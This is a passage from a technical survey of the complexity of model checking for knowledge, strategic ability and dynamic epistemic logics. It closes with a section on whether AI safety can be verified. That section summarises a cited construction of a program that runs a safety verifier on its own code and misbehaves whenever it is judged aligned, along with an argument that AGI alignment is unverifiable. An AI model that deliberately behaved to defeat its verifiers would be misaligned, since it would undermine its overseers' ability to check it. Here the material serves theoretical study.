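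The tool then runs the labelling algorithm on whole sets. For K_i φ, it takes the reachable states where φ is false, adds every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them, and removes all of these from the set of reachable states. K_i φ is true in the states that remain. In the first payment model, p is false only at w3, and the agent cannot distinguish w2 from w3, so only w1 remains. This is the only world where the agent knows of the approval. For common knowledge, the tool keeps adding indistinguishable states until the set stops growing. This is easy to detect because each set has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order of the variables.

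The order of the variables greatly affects the size of the diagram. The formula (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) ∨ …, with 40 variables in 20 pairs, has a diagram of about 40 nodes if the two members of each pair are adjacent in the order. If all the odd-numbered variables come first, the diagram has about two million nodes, because it needs separate nodes for every combination of values of those 20 variables. Some sets have large diagrams in every order, so the method does not avoid the worst case.

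According to Lomuscio and Penczek, the largest models that MCMAS can usefully verify have around 10^12 reachable states, although this depends on the example. The number of possible states, including those the system never reaches, can exceed 10^30.

Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one by merging states. The small-model proofs did this too, but they started from the full model, whereas a tool has to build the smaller model directly from the program. If every transition of the original system, and every pair of states that an agent cannot tell apart, has a counterpart in the smaller model, then a requirement such as "whenever the agent pays, it knows of the approval" holds in the original if it holds in the smaller model. If it fails in the smaller model, the engineer has to check whether the counterexample is real or results from the merging.

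A third approach, bounded model checking, looks only for counterexamples of limited length. The tool writes "there is a violation within k steps" as a propositional formula, gives it to a satisfiability solver, and increases k if the solver finds nothing. A violation of the payment requirement consists of two paths, one to a state where the agent pays and one to a state that looks the same to the agent but where nobody has approved the payment. Each further knowledge operator adds at least one path. The method can find errors in systems too large for decision diagrams, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the requirement holds until k reaches the length of the longest path that might matter, which can be as large as the number of states.

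### What an agent can bring about

The requirements so far concern what an agent knows when it acts. A designer may also want to know whether the agent can achieve something no matter what the others do, or whether two agents could bypass a safeguard by working together. Three logics can express these abilities.

Marc Pauly introduced Coalition Logic, in which [C]φ means that the members of group C can choose actions that make φ true at the next moment, whatever everyone else does. The logic's neighbourhood models list the sets of outcomes that each group can enforce.

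Alternating-time Temporal Logic, or ATL, extends this to any number of steps. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ means that group A has a strategy that keeps φ true forever, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true. In ATL, every temporal operator, such as G or F, must come directly after a group operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The larger logic ATL* drops this restriction. CTL is the special case of ATL where the group is either all agents ("in some future") or no agents ("in all futures").

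In Strategy Logic, formulas can name strategies. For example, a formula can express that there is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, φ eventually becomes true if the agent follows x and the supervisor follows y. A formula can also assign the same strategy to two agents, or express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by deviating alone.

### The same action in situations that look the same

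In a variant of the first payment model, the agent must choose between paying the invoice and holding it. It should pay exactly when the supervisor has approved. The strategy "pay at w1 and w2, hold at w3" always succeeds, but the agent cannot follow it. The agent sees no message either at w2, where the approval message got lost, or at w3, where there was no approval.

A strategy that an agent can carry out must prescribe the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. Logicians call such a strategy uniform. Here the agent can distinguish two situations, message and no message, and has two actions, so there are four uniform strategies instead of eight.

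The uniform strategy "always pay" leads to the right outcome at w2, and "pay only if there is a message" does at w3, but no uniform strategy works at both. The agent therefore knows that some uniform strategy works, but not which one. Under the objective reading of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, a uniform strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, so the agent has the ability at w2. Under the subjective reading, the strategy has to succeed from every state the agent considers possible, so the agent does not have the ability. The subjective reading is the relevant one for a designer who wants the agent to know what to do.

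Groups complicate this further, because a strategy might be known to every member, to one leader, or only to the members together. Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* describes a company that cannot tell whether the market favours small firms or large ones. Neither of its two advisers can identify a successful strategy alone, but in one phase of the market they can by pooling their information.

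### From polynomial time to an NP oracle

If all agents can see the complete state, a simple algorithm finds the states from which a group can keep φ true forever. It starts with all states where φ is true. It then deletes every state where the group has no joint action that keeps the system inside the remaining set, whatever the other agents do, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be large, since 20 agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions in every state.

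In this setting, a group that can achieve an ATL goal with perfect recall can also achieve it without memory, because an action that is good the first time the group reaches a state is good on every later visit.

Jamroga and Penczek illustrate the logic with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays put. If only robot 1 pushes, it moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0, and if only robot 2 pushes, it moves the other way. To check whether robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1, the algorithm starts with positions 0 and 2. At 0 robot 1 can wait, and the carriage either stays or moves to 2. At 2 robot 1 can push, and the carriage either stays or moves to 0. The algorithm therefore removes neither position, and robot 1 can avoid position 1 from both.

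Now suppose that robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at 0 and 2. It would have to wait at one position and push at the other, but a uniform strategy must choose the same action at both. The algorithm evaluated each position correctly on its own, but the two choices cannot belong to the same uniform strategy. A choice in one state now fixes the choice in every state that looks the same to the robot, including states that matter only much later, so a program can no longer build the strategy state by state.

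The program can still guess a complete uniform strategy and check it. For agents without memory, a strategy is a table with one action for each observation. The program deletes all transitions that the strategy rules out, then uses the CTL algorithm to check whether the goal holds in all remaining futures. Checking a single ability is therefore in NP. An ATL formula can contain several abilities, some nested inside others and some negated, so the program checks the innermost ones first and uses each result to check the formula around it.

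Model checking ATL with partial information and no memory is complete for Δ₂^P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. The lower bound uses uniformity to encode truth values. Each occurrence of a variable in a propositional formula becomes a state where an agent chooses "true" or "false". The agent cannot tell occurrences of the same variable apart, so it has to choose the same value at all of them.

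For explicit systems, the results are as follows.

| Logic | Full information | Partial information, no memory | Partial information, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | P | between NP and Δ₂^P; P for groups of at most two | the same as without memory |
| ATL | P | Δ₂^P-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete without memory, doubly exponential time with perfect recall | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

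The entries for Coalition Logic with partial information use the subjective reading. Memory does not matter in that row because a strategy in this logic covers only one step. Memory matters in ATL* even with full information, because a goal such as "p at the next moment and not p at the one after" may require an agent to act differently on its second visit to the same state.

### Two agents simulate a Turing machine

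The inventors of ATL announced that model checking it is undecidable under partial information and perfect recall, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and others repeated the claim for years. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. According to Jamroga and Penczek, the result did not follow from earlier theorems about games, contrary to what most people had thought. Some of those theorems allowed more complicated rules or winning conditions than an ATL model can express, and others applied only to ATL*.

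The proof turns any Turing machine into a system with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can keep the proposition "ok" true forever exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is the same for every machine, so the difficulty comes entirely from the system.

Here each history holds only one tape cell or a separator between two cells, and all histories of the same length together make up a configuration of the machine. In the undecidability proofs for knowledge and time, a single run or history held a whole configuration. Agent 3 makes the histories branch, which adds new cells to the tape. Pairs of neighbouring histories are indistinguishable alternately to agent 1 and to agent 2, which links the histories into a chain that forms the tape.

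Suppose that the machine reads a symbol and has to move right:

1. In the history for the cell being read, agent 1 can avoid an error only by choosing the action that names the machine's move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the separator to its right, so it must choose the same action there. The separator now records the move.
3. In the separator's history, agent 2 must now name the same move to avoid an error. It cannot tell this history from the one for the next cell, so it acts the same way there, and that cell receives the machine's reading head and new internal state.

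For a move to the left, the two agents exchange roles. Each step of the machine takes two steps of the system. If the machine halts, the agents have no move to name, and "ok" becomes false whatever they do. The proof does not need a common knowledge operator, because uniformity forces the agents to pass information along the chain.

Model checking is undecidable only if there are at least two agents with different information. It is decidable and EXPTIME-complete for a single agent with perfect recall, and also decidable for groups whose members can communicate without restriction.

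### Abilities in succinctly described systems

Most of these results measure complexity in the size of an explicitly represented system. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines the complexity for agents with partial information and no memory when Boolean variables and formulas describe the system, as in the input to MCMAS or MCK.

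| Logic | Explicit system | Succinct system |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL*, either reading | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL, either reading | Δ₂^P | P^NEXP |
| Coalition Logic, objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic, subjective | between NP and Δ₂^P | P^NEXP |

All the entries for succinct systems are completeness results. P^NEXP contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXPTIME. AEXP(poly) contains the problems solvable in exponential time by an algorithm that may switch polynomially many times between two kinds of guess, "there is a choice that works" and "every choice works". It includes P^NEXP and lies within EXPSPACE. Both classes include EXPTIME, so the problems for every entry except PSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

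The jump occurs because a strategy is a table with a row for each observation. An agent that observes 40 variables has about a trillion possible observations, so just writing down a guessed strategy takes exponential time. For ATL, the algorithm of He and colleagues first constructs the explicit system. Then, for each group operator in the formula, it checks at every state whether some uniform strategy works. This takes exponentially many checks, but only as many rounds of them as the formula has group operators. The problems solvable in this way are exactly those in P^NEXP.

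Strategy Logic is harder because its formulas can alternate between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". If an agent observes ten variables and chooses between two actions, its strategy is a Boolean function with ten inputs, so a statement about strategies can express a statement about unknown Boolean functions. The lower bound holds even for formulas that have no knowledge operators and refer only to the next two steps.

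In Coalition Logic, the objective reading of ability depends only on the actions in the current state, which take little space to write down. The subjective reading requires the group's choices to succeed from every state that some member considers possible. There can be exponentially many such states, and the members may see different things in each.

The table corrects a 2015 claim by Huang, Chen and Su that ATL and ATL* are NEXPTIME-complete for succinct systems under the objective reading. He and colleagues find both halves of the proof invalid. For the lower bound, Huang, Chen and Su used a formula about a single step, which belongs to Coalition Logic and can be checked in polynomial memory. For the upper bound, they described an algorithm that switches between the two kinds of guess polynomially often, which shows that the problem is in AEXP(poly) but does not show that it is in NEXPTIME.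 The claim is also intuitively doubtful, because an ATL formula can state that a group is *not* able to do something, and guessing one strategy cannot show that none works.

An older result seems to contradict the new one because the two measure the input differently. Jamroga and Penczek use another kind of compact description, which lists each agent's local states one by one. They report that checking ATL on these descriptions is PSPACE-complete with partial information and no memory, but EXPTIME-complete with full information. For twenty agents with four local states each, one uniform strategy per agent takes 80 table rows in total, while a strategy based on full information takes about a trillion rows for each agent. Partial information makes the check easier in this setting because it leaves fewer strategies to search. For an engineer, the number of different observations an agent can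 make may therefore matter more than the number of states in the system.

He and colleagues also suggest that MCMAS, which supports ATL but not ATL*, could be extended to ATL*. Checking ATL* appears to be harder than checking ATL on explicit systems, but on succinct systems, which MCMAS takes as input, the two problems are in the same complexity class. Whether this leads to an efficient checker for ATL* is still open.

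### Ways around the bounds

Restricting what each agent can observe can make model checking with perfect recall decidable. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed how to transfer decidability results from games to ATL\*, including results for games with hierarchical observation. In these games, the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. The Turing machine construction violates this condition because agents 1 and 2 each observe something that the other does not. So does the payment model, where the agent sees only the message and the supervisor sees only the approval. If the supervisor could also see whether the message had arrived, the two would form a hierarchy. However, decidability does not guarantee a short running time.

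Another approach is to limit the agents' memory. An engineer can give each agent b bits of storage, make these bits part of what it observes, and let it rewrite them with every action. This reduces the problem to one about memoryless agents in a larger system, where each agent's storage multiplies the number of states by 2^b. A strategy found this way also works for agents with perfect recall. If no strategy exists with b bits, one may still exist with more.

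Increasing b without limit does not solve the general problem. In some systems in Dima and Ţiplea's construction, the two agents can succeed only with infinite memory. Otherwise, one could search for a strategy with more and more bits while running the Turing machine, and either the search or the machine would always stop. That would decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

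Approximation replaces the hard question of whether a group can achieve a goal with easier tests that can rule the ability out or confirm it. If a group cannot achieve a goal with full information, it cannot do so with less, and for ATL goals the polynomial-time algorithm can check the full-information case. For example, robot 1 cannot make sure that the carriage ever reaches position 1, even if it sees everything, because robot 2 can always copy its action and keep the carriage still. Robot 1 therefore cannot do so when it sees only colours, with or without memory. Conversely, any uniform strategy that passes the check shows that the group has the ability. The full-information test is inconclusive when full information is enough to achieve the goal, as it is for keeping the carriage away from position 1.

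Any method can supply the uniform strategy, including machine learning. For example, a neural network can be trained to play the game with only the agent's observations as input, so its strategy is uniform. A model checker then tests whether the goal holds in all futures in which the agent follows the network. Training errors can produce a bad candidate strategy but not a false proof, because the proof depends only on the checker and the model.

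For succinct systems, this division of labour also avoids the trillion-row table. The network describes a strategy compactly, and once it is fixed, only an ordinary temporal requirement on a succinct system remains to be checked. For an ATL goal, this check takes memory polynomial in the combined size of the system and the network. The hard part is finding a strategy, and training may fail to produce one that passes the check even when the group has one.

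## Knowledge that changes through communication, since 2006

Dynamic epistemic logic describes each act of communication separately and computes the agents' new knowledge from their old knowledge and this description. An engineer using it does not have to describe every state the system could pass through. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced the method in 1998. Carsten Lutz settled the complexity of its simplest case, public announcements, in 2006. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) settled the general case.

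### A message that may not arrive

An event model is like a relational model, but with events in place of worlds. For each agent, it records which events the agent cannot tell apart. Every event has a precondition, a formula that must be true at a world for the event to happen there. It may also have postconditions, which change the truth values of basic propositions.

Consider the payment example just after the supervisor has decided but before any message can have arrived. There are two worlds: u1, where the payment is approved (p), and u2, where it is not. The supervisor can tell them apart and the agent cannot. Two events are possible:

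- e1: the approval message arrives. The precondition is p, and the postcondition makes m ("the agent received the message") true.
- e2: no message arrives. This can happen at either world and changes no basic proposition.

The agent can tell e1 from e2 and the supervisor cannot.

The product update pairs every world with every event that can happen there. Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but e1 cannot happen at u2, so three remain. An agent considers a pair possible if it considers both the world and the event possible.

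| New world | p | m | The agent considers possible | The supervisor considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u1, e1) | true | true | (u1, e1) | (u1, e1), (u1, e2) |
| (u1, e2) | true | false | (u1, e2), (u2, e2) | (u1, e1), (u1, e2) |
| (u2, e2) | false | false | (u1, e2), (u2, e2) | (u2, e2) |

This is the original payment model, with worlds w1, w2 and w3. If the agent now sends an acknowledgement that may also get lost, both "it arrives" and "nothing arrives" are possible in w1, but only one of them is possible in each of w2 and w3. The next model therefore has four worlds.

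*DEL-based epistemic planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) shows the same growth in the story of two generals who must attack together and whose only messenger may be captured. The models grow from two worlds to five, with each delivered message adding one. As with acknowledgements of the approval message, no number of deliveries produces common knowledge, because the worlds form a chain that always ends in a world where the first general has not decided to attack.

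The language gains formulas of the form [E, e]φ, which mean that φ is true after event e of event model E, if e can happen. At u1, K_a p is true after e1 and false after e2.

### Announcements that everyone hears

A public announcement is an event model with a single event, which every agent recognises. Its precondition is the announced formula, so the update deletes the worlds where that formula is false.

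The card puzzle of Alice, Betty and Eve uses cards numbered 0 to 6 and has 140 possible deals. If Alice announces that her hand is 012, 034, 056, 135 or 246, 20 deals remain, since Eve can hold any of four cards for each of the five hands. No two of these hands share more than one card, so Betty's three cards rule out all but one of them. Eve can also rule out some hands, but she still cannot tell who holds any of the other six cards.

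Announcing a true formula can make it false. The formula p ∧ ¬K_a p, "the payment is approved and the agent does not know it", is true only at w2. Announcing it there deletes w1 and w3. The agent knows p at the one remaining world, so the formula is now false.

Model checking stays polynomial because the model never grows. To check whether φ is true after an announcement of ψ, a program labels the worlds where ψ is true, deletes the others, and runs the labelling algorithm for φ on the worlds that remain.

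Satisfiability looks harder because translating announcements away can make a formula much longer. Every formula with announcements has an equivalent without them, but the translation copies the announced formula. "After ψ is announced, the agent knows p" becomes ψ → K_a(ψ → p), which contains ψ twice. If ψ itself contains an announcement, the copying repeats, and 20 levels of nesting produce more than a million copies. For some properties, any equivalent formula without announcements is exponentially longer.

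Lutz nevertheless proved that satisfiability with several agents remains in PSPACE. A search needs only a polynomial number of marks at each world, because each occurrence of a subformula comes after one fixed list of announcements. For each occurrence, one mark records whether the world survives that list and another records whether the subformula is then true. The search can still proceed one branch at a time.

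### Why event models are harder

| Language, with several agents | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge only | P | PSPACE-complete |
| public announcements | P | PSPACE-complete |
| event models, with a choice between events | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

Each update with an event model can multiply the number of worlds. After 20 updates, a three-world model grows to more than three million worlds if each event model has two events that can happen in any world.

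The model-checking algorithm of Aucher and Schwarzentruber avoids building this model by representing each world as an original world and the list of events that have happened there, which here means one world and 20 events. To check K_a φ, it goes through all the combinations that the agent considers possible, one at a time, and tests the preconditions. This takes polynomial memory but possibly exponential time.

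A reduction from quantified Boolean formulas gives the matching lower bound. It represents "q_i is true" by a chain of exactly i links from the actual world to a dead end. One event model adds this chain, and another changes nothing. "For every value of q_i" then becomes "whichever event model is applied", and "there is a value of q_i" becomes "for at least one of the two event models". The proof needs only one agent, and every event's precondition is trivially true.

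When checking satisfiability, a subformula can now follow many different lists of events instead of one. After 20 event models with two events each, there are more than a million possible lists, and the subformula may be true after some and false after others. A program that guesses all these truth values runs in exponential time, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME.

Aucher and Schwarzentruber prove that this bound is the best possible by encoding the same kind of tiling problem as in the lower bound for perfect recall, but for a grid with 2^n squares on each side. A short formula, much like the tree formula for K, forces a tree whose leaves represent the squares. Several leaves can represent the same square, and these must all carry the same tile. The formula ensures this with a sequence of 2n choices between two events. Each choice fixes one binary digit of a square's coordinates and removes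 the leaves with the other digit. After the last choice, only the leaves for one square remain, and the formula requires them to carry the same tile. This requirement applies to every sequence of choices, so it covers every square.

### Which features of the language matter

The tiling proof depends on an operator for choice, usually called union, which expresses "whichever of these two events happens". Without it, the formula would have to list every sequence of choices and would be exponentially long. Whether satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard without union was an open question in 2013. Adding an operator for "first this, then that" does not change the complexity. Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss proved in 2005 that adding an operator for repeating an event any finite number of times makes satisfiability undecidable, even if the only events are public announcements.

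Aucher and Schwarzentruber put no conditions on the agents' relations. For S5, de Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, determined how the complexity of model checking depends on the number of agents, on postconditions and on choice:

| S5 agents | Choice between events | Postconditions | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | no | no | P |
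| one | no | yes | Δ₂^P-hard |
| one | yes | with or without | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more | with or without | with or without | PSPACE-complete |

The first row is easy because two worlds that a single S5 agent cannot tell apart differ only in their basic propositions. If those propositions have the same truth values in both worlds, the program can merge the worlds. Events without postconditions cannot produce new combinations of truth values, so the relevant part of the model never grows after merging. Events with postconditions can produce new combinations, up to 2^n for n propositions.

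Checking is PSPACE-hard even with two agents, three basic propositions and only semi-private announcements. In a semi-private announcement, some agents learn which of two statements is true, while the others learn only that those agents have been told. De Haan and van de Pol give the example of Ayla flipping a coin in front of Blair, who sees that Ayla has looked at the coin but not how it landed. Such events are common wherever agents have private channels, and restricting a design to them does not make checking polynomial-time in the worst case.

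### Looking for a plan

The designer often does not know which messages the agents should send. Epistemic planning is the problem of deciding whether, starting from a given model, some sequence of actions from a finite list makes a goal formula true. Each action is an event model with one event marked as the one that actually happens.

Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with a number puzzle. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Each may say only whether they know the other's number. Suppose Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. There are six possible worlds at the start. When Anne says that she does not know Bill's number, the worlds where she has 0 or 6 are ruled out, because in those she would have known his number. Bill can now rule out 0, so he says that he knows Anne's number. This leaves only the worlds where the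 numbers are 2 and 1 or 4 and 5, so Anne then knows Bill's number too. If the numbers only go up to 2, no plan lets both learn the other's number. Anne knows Bill's number from the start, and nothing she may say tells Bill whether she has 0 or 2.

A program can always check a proposed plan by computing the product updates in order and then evaluating the goal. It can also search for a plan by trying all plans in order of length. This search halts if some plan reaches the goal, but it may run forever if none does.

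Planning about plain facts avoids this difficulty because n propositions have only 2^n states, so a planning program eventually has nothing new to try. When agents reason about one another's knowledge, the models can keep growing, as they do for the two generals. A growing model can serve as a computer's memory, with the actions as computing steps and the goal as reaching a certain point in the computation. Deciding whether a plan exists would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program reaches that point.

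### How much an action may depend on knowledge

An infinite supply of models does not by itself make planning undecidable. Bolander and colleagues classify planning problems by how deeply knowledge operators nest in the preconditions and postconditions. Here a postcondition can set a proposition to whatever truth value a given formula had before the event. With the one case that they left open and that has since been settled, the results are:

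| Preconditions | No postconditions | Postconditions about plain facts | Postconditions about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| about plain facts | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| nesting depth 1 | undecidable (2026) | undecidable | undecidable |
| nesting depth 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

In the PSPACE-complete case, the order of the actions does not matter, and the goal's nesting depth limits how many times repeating an action can be useful. For an action of size 10 and a goal of depth 3, the limit is 1,000. The program therefore only has to guess how many times to use each action and check the result, without building the model.

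If postconditions may change plain facts, the order of events matters, but the problem remains decidable. Which events can happen at a world depends only on which propositions are true there, and there are finitely many combinations of these. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string of symbols once, can therefore read a starting world followed by a list of events and check whether the events could have happened in that order. Other automata read two such histories side by side and check whether an agent can tell them apart. Standard constructions for "and", "not" and "there is" combine these automata into one that accepts exactly the plans that achieve the goal, so a plan exists if this automaton accepts any input.

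This method fails if preconditions or postconditions can refer to knowledge, because what happens at one world then depends on the worlds it links to. Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and François Schwarzentruber used this dependence to simulate a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. A chain of worlds represents the row, with links that alternate between the two agents. A formula of depth one is enough to check the neighbouring cells, and every step adds two worlds at each end so that the row never runs out. Two S5 agents, three actions and six propositions suffice for the simulation, and only the initial model varies between instances, while the actions and the goal stay fixed.

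Without postconditions, an action cannot write a new symbol into a world. It can still copy and delete worlds, so the length of a chain of worlds can serve as a counter. A machine with two counters can compute anything a Turing machine can. The proof by Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and Schwarzentruber needs preconditions of depth two, which left the case of depth one open.

### The case that remained open until 2026

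Achilleos (April 2026) showed in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that planning is undecidable with preconditions of depth one and no postconditions. He used Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The input is a set of dominoes, each with one string of zeros and ones at the top and another at the bottom. The question is whether some sequence of them, with repetitions allowed, reads the same at the top and bottom.

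For example, take these three dominoes:

| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The sequence A, C, B, C gives 101110011 in both rows. No algorithm can determine for every set of dominoes whether such a sequence exists.

Achilleos turns the dominoes into a planning problem. The model has a starting world with two branches, one for the top string and one for the bottom, and each bit of a string is a world on its branch. A plan goes through three stages:

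1. For each domino, there is an action that appends its top string to one branch and its bottom string to the other. Without postconditions, the action cannot create a world with a new bit. It copies one from a small loop of worlds at the end of the branch, which contains both a 0 and a 1 and remains available for the next domino.
2. A single action removes the two loops and a marker that permits the adding of dominoes. No later action can bring the marker back, so the strings are now final.
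3. Two further actions, "remove 0" and "remove 1", delete the last world from both branches if both carry the named bit. If either branch ends in the other bit or is already empty, the action leaves a permanent sign of failure.

The goal requires that the plan has used at least one domino, both branches are empty and there is no sign of failure. The plan can reach this goal exactly when the two strings are equal. In the example, the plan has 14 actions, of which four add dominoes, one ends the first stage and nine remove the bits.

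Preconditions of depth one are enough because each event depends only on conditions that can be checked within one link. For instance, a world is the last on its branch if it links to no further bit. The construction works for two or more agents even in S5, where separator worlds and alternating links mark the direction of the branches. It also works for one agent in K, T and S4.

The exception is planning for a single agent that knows what it does not know, as in S5, which is NP-complete with these preconditions and no postconditions. After merging duplicates, any two worlds the agent considers possible differ on some proposition, and an action can only delete worlds. An action that deletes none does not help, so a plan needs at most as many steps as there are worlds at the start. An algorithm can therefore guess a plan within this bound and check it.

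The problem is NP-hard because propositional satisfiability can be encoded in it. Each variable has a world in the initial model and an action that deletes that world. The goal is the propositional formula with each variable q replaced by "the agent considers q's world possible", so choosing which worlds to delete amounts to choosing truth values.

Achilleos concludes that nesting depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions keep the problem decidable. One restriction is a limit on the plan's length. Planning is then PSPACE-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of 50 takes 50 symbols. Another restriction, that no two events of an action can happen at the same world, prevents the model from growing. Planning is then NP-complete without postconditions and PSPACE-complete with them. Public and semi-private announcements meet this condition, but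 a message that may get lost does not, because at u1 it can either arrive or not.

In the payment system, an action "pay" with the precondition K_a p and a postcondition that marks the invoice as paid belongs to a class for which planning is undecidable. In the original model, the agent knows of the approval exactly when the message has arrived. If this remains true throughout the plan, the engineer can replace the precondition K_a p with m. If the other actions also depend only on plain facts, an algorithm can then always determine whether a plan exists.

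### Any announcement at all

A planner chooses from a finite list of actions. Three logics have operators for asking whether any truthful announcement could bring about a goal, for example that a colleague learns a secret and an eavesdropper does not. In arbitrary public announcement logic, the announcement can be any true formula about knowledge. In group announcement logic, the members of a group announce things they know. In coalition announcement logic, the group must succeed whatever the other agents announce at the same time.

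*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for all three logics with two or more agents and decidable with one. Earlier proofs for the first two logics needed five agents. The 2024 version corrects an error that Yuta Assami found in one formula of the original proof.

This proof also uses tiles, but on an infinite grid. A statement about every possible announcement is in effect a statement about every set of worlds that some formula can pick out, which makes the language expressive enough to force a model to look like a grid. Model checking remains decidable because an announcement can leave only finitely many different sets of worlds in a finite model. Model checking for group announcements is PSPACE-complete.

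Even when a suitable announcement exists, the speaker may not know which one it is. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that the speaker may need different announcements in worlds it cannot tell apart, just as the payment agent needed different uniform strategies at w2 and w3.

### Storing the model in a checker

SMCDEL, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, takes as input a set of propositions, a law that every world must satisfy, and the propositions each agent can observe. This input describes the worlds without listing them. The payment model needs two propositions, p and m, and the law m → p. The agent observes m and the supervisor observes p. A public announcement adds a condition to the law. SMCDEL stores the law as a binary decision diagram, which MCMAS also uses to store sets of states.

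*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with explicit models and mental programs. A mental program is a short set of instructions for turning a world into one that the agent considers possible there. For an agent that observes only m, the program leaves m unchanged and sets every other proposition to any value.

| Language | Explicit model | SMCDEL's structures | Mental programs |
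|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge only | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| public announcements | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| event models | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the first two rows, succinct input makes checking harder, as usual. If an agent observes everything except q, then "the agent knows φ" means "φ is true for both values of q", so a formula about several such agents can express any quantified Boolean formula. With event models, checking was already PSPACE-complete for explicit models, and a shorter description of the system does not raise it to a higher class. Behnke and colleagues therefore recommend writing a system in one of the compact forms from the start.

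The algorithm SMCDEL runs can still need exponential memory. For example, announcing the earlier formula with 40 variables in 20 pairs produces a diagram of about two million nodes if the order of the variables is unfavourable. Behnke and colleagues give another algorithm that stores only the list of announcements and consults it to check whether a world has survived. This needs polynomial memory but can take exponential time, because the program may have to go through all 2^40 combinations of truth values in the example.

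Neither compact form is always shorter than the other. The same formula can be written as a short mental program, but every translation of that program into a decision diagram is exponentially larger. An example in the other direction is an agent that observes everything in a system where exactly half of 40 propositions are true. The diagram for its relation is a grid of about 1,600 nodes, whereas the mental program that Behnke and colleagues construct has a length of about 42 million. They conjecture that such growth is sometimes unavoidable.

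In benchmarks, SMCDEL's structures have outperformed explicit models. Behnke and colleagues have improved an existing checker that uses mental programs, and they plan to compare the running times of all three methods.

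## Arbitrary programs and restricted classes of agents, since 2014

The decidable cases so far all start from a formula or from a system that an engineer has described by its states or by its variables and rules. An AI agent is a program, and in general a program can use any amount of memory and run for any length of time. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no tool can always determine whether an arbitrary program meets a requirement such as "never pay without an approval". Several papers from 2025 and 2026 conclude that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system, which is a stronger claim than Rice's theorem supports.

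### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M ever halts on a given input i. Alan Turing had already proved this problem undecidable. Suppose a tool could determine of every program whether it ever pays an unapproved invoice. For any M and i, we could write a new program that does the following with each invoice:

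1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. Pay the invoice, whether or not anyone has approved it.

The new program makes unapproved payments if M halts on i. Otherwise, it never reaches step 2 and pays nothing. We could therefore use the tool to decide whether M halts on i, which no algorithm can do in general.

The same construction works for every non-trivial semantic property. A program that never halts on any input either has the property or lacks it, and for step 2 we choose a program for which the opposite is true. Whether the new program has the property then depends on whether M halts.

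Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a program that defeats any proposed verifier. It runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verdict is wrong either way.

A tool can eventually find any violation of the payment requirement by running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and stopping at the first unapproved payment. If there is no violation, the tool runs forever.

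### The argument that nobody can verify safety

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, develops the argument furthest. It runs as follows:

- Safety concerns what a system does, not how its code is written, so it is a non-trivial semantic property.
- An artificial general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it.
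- Restricting attention to finite hardware does not help. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures, so no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.
- If the system rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe version will have a safe successor.
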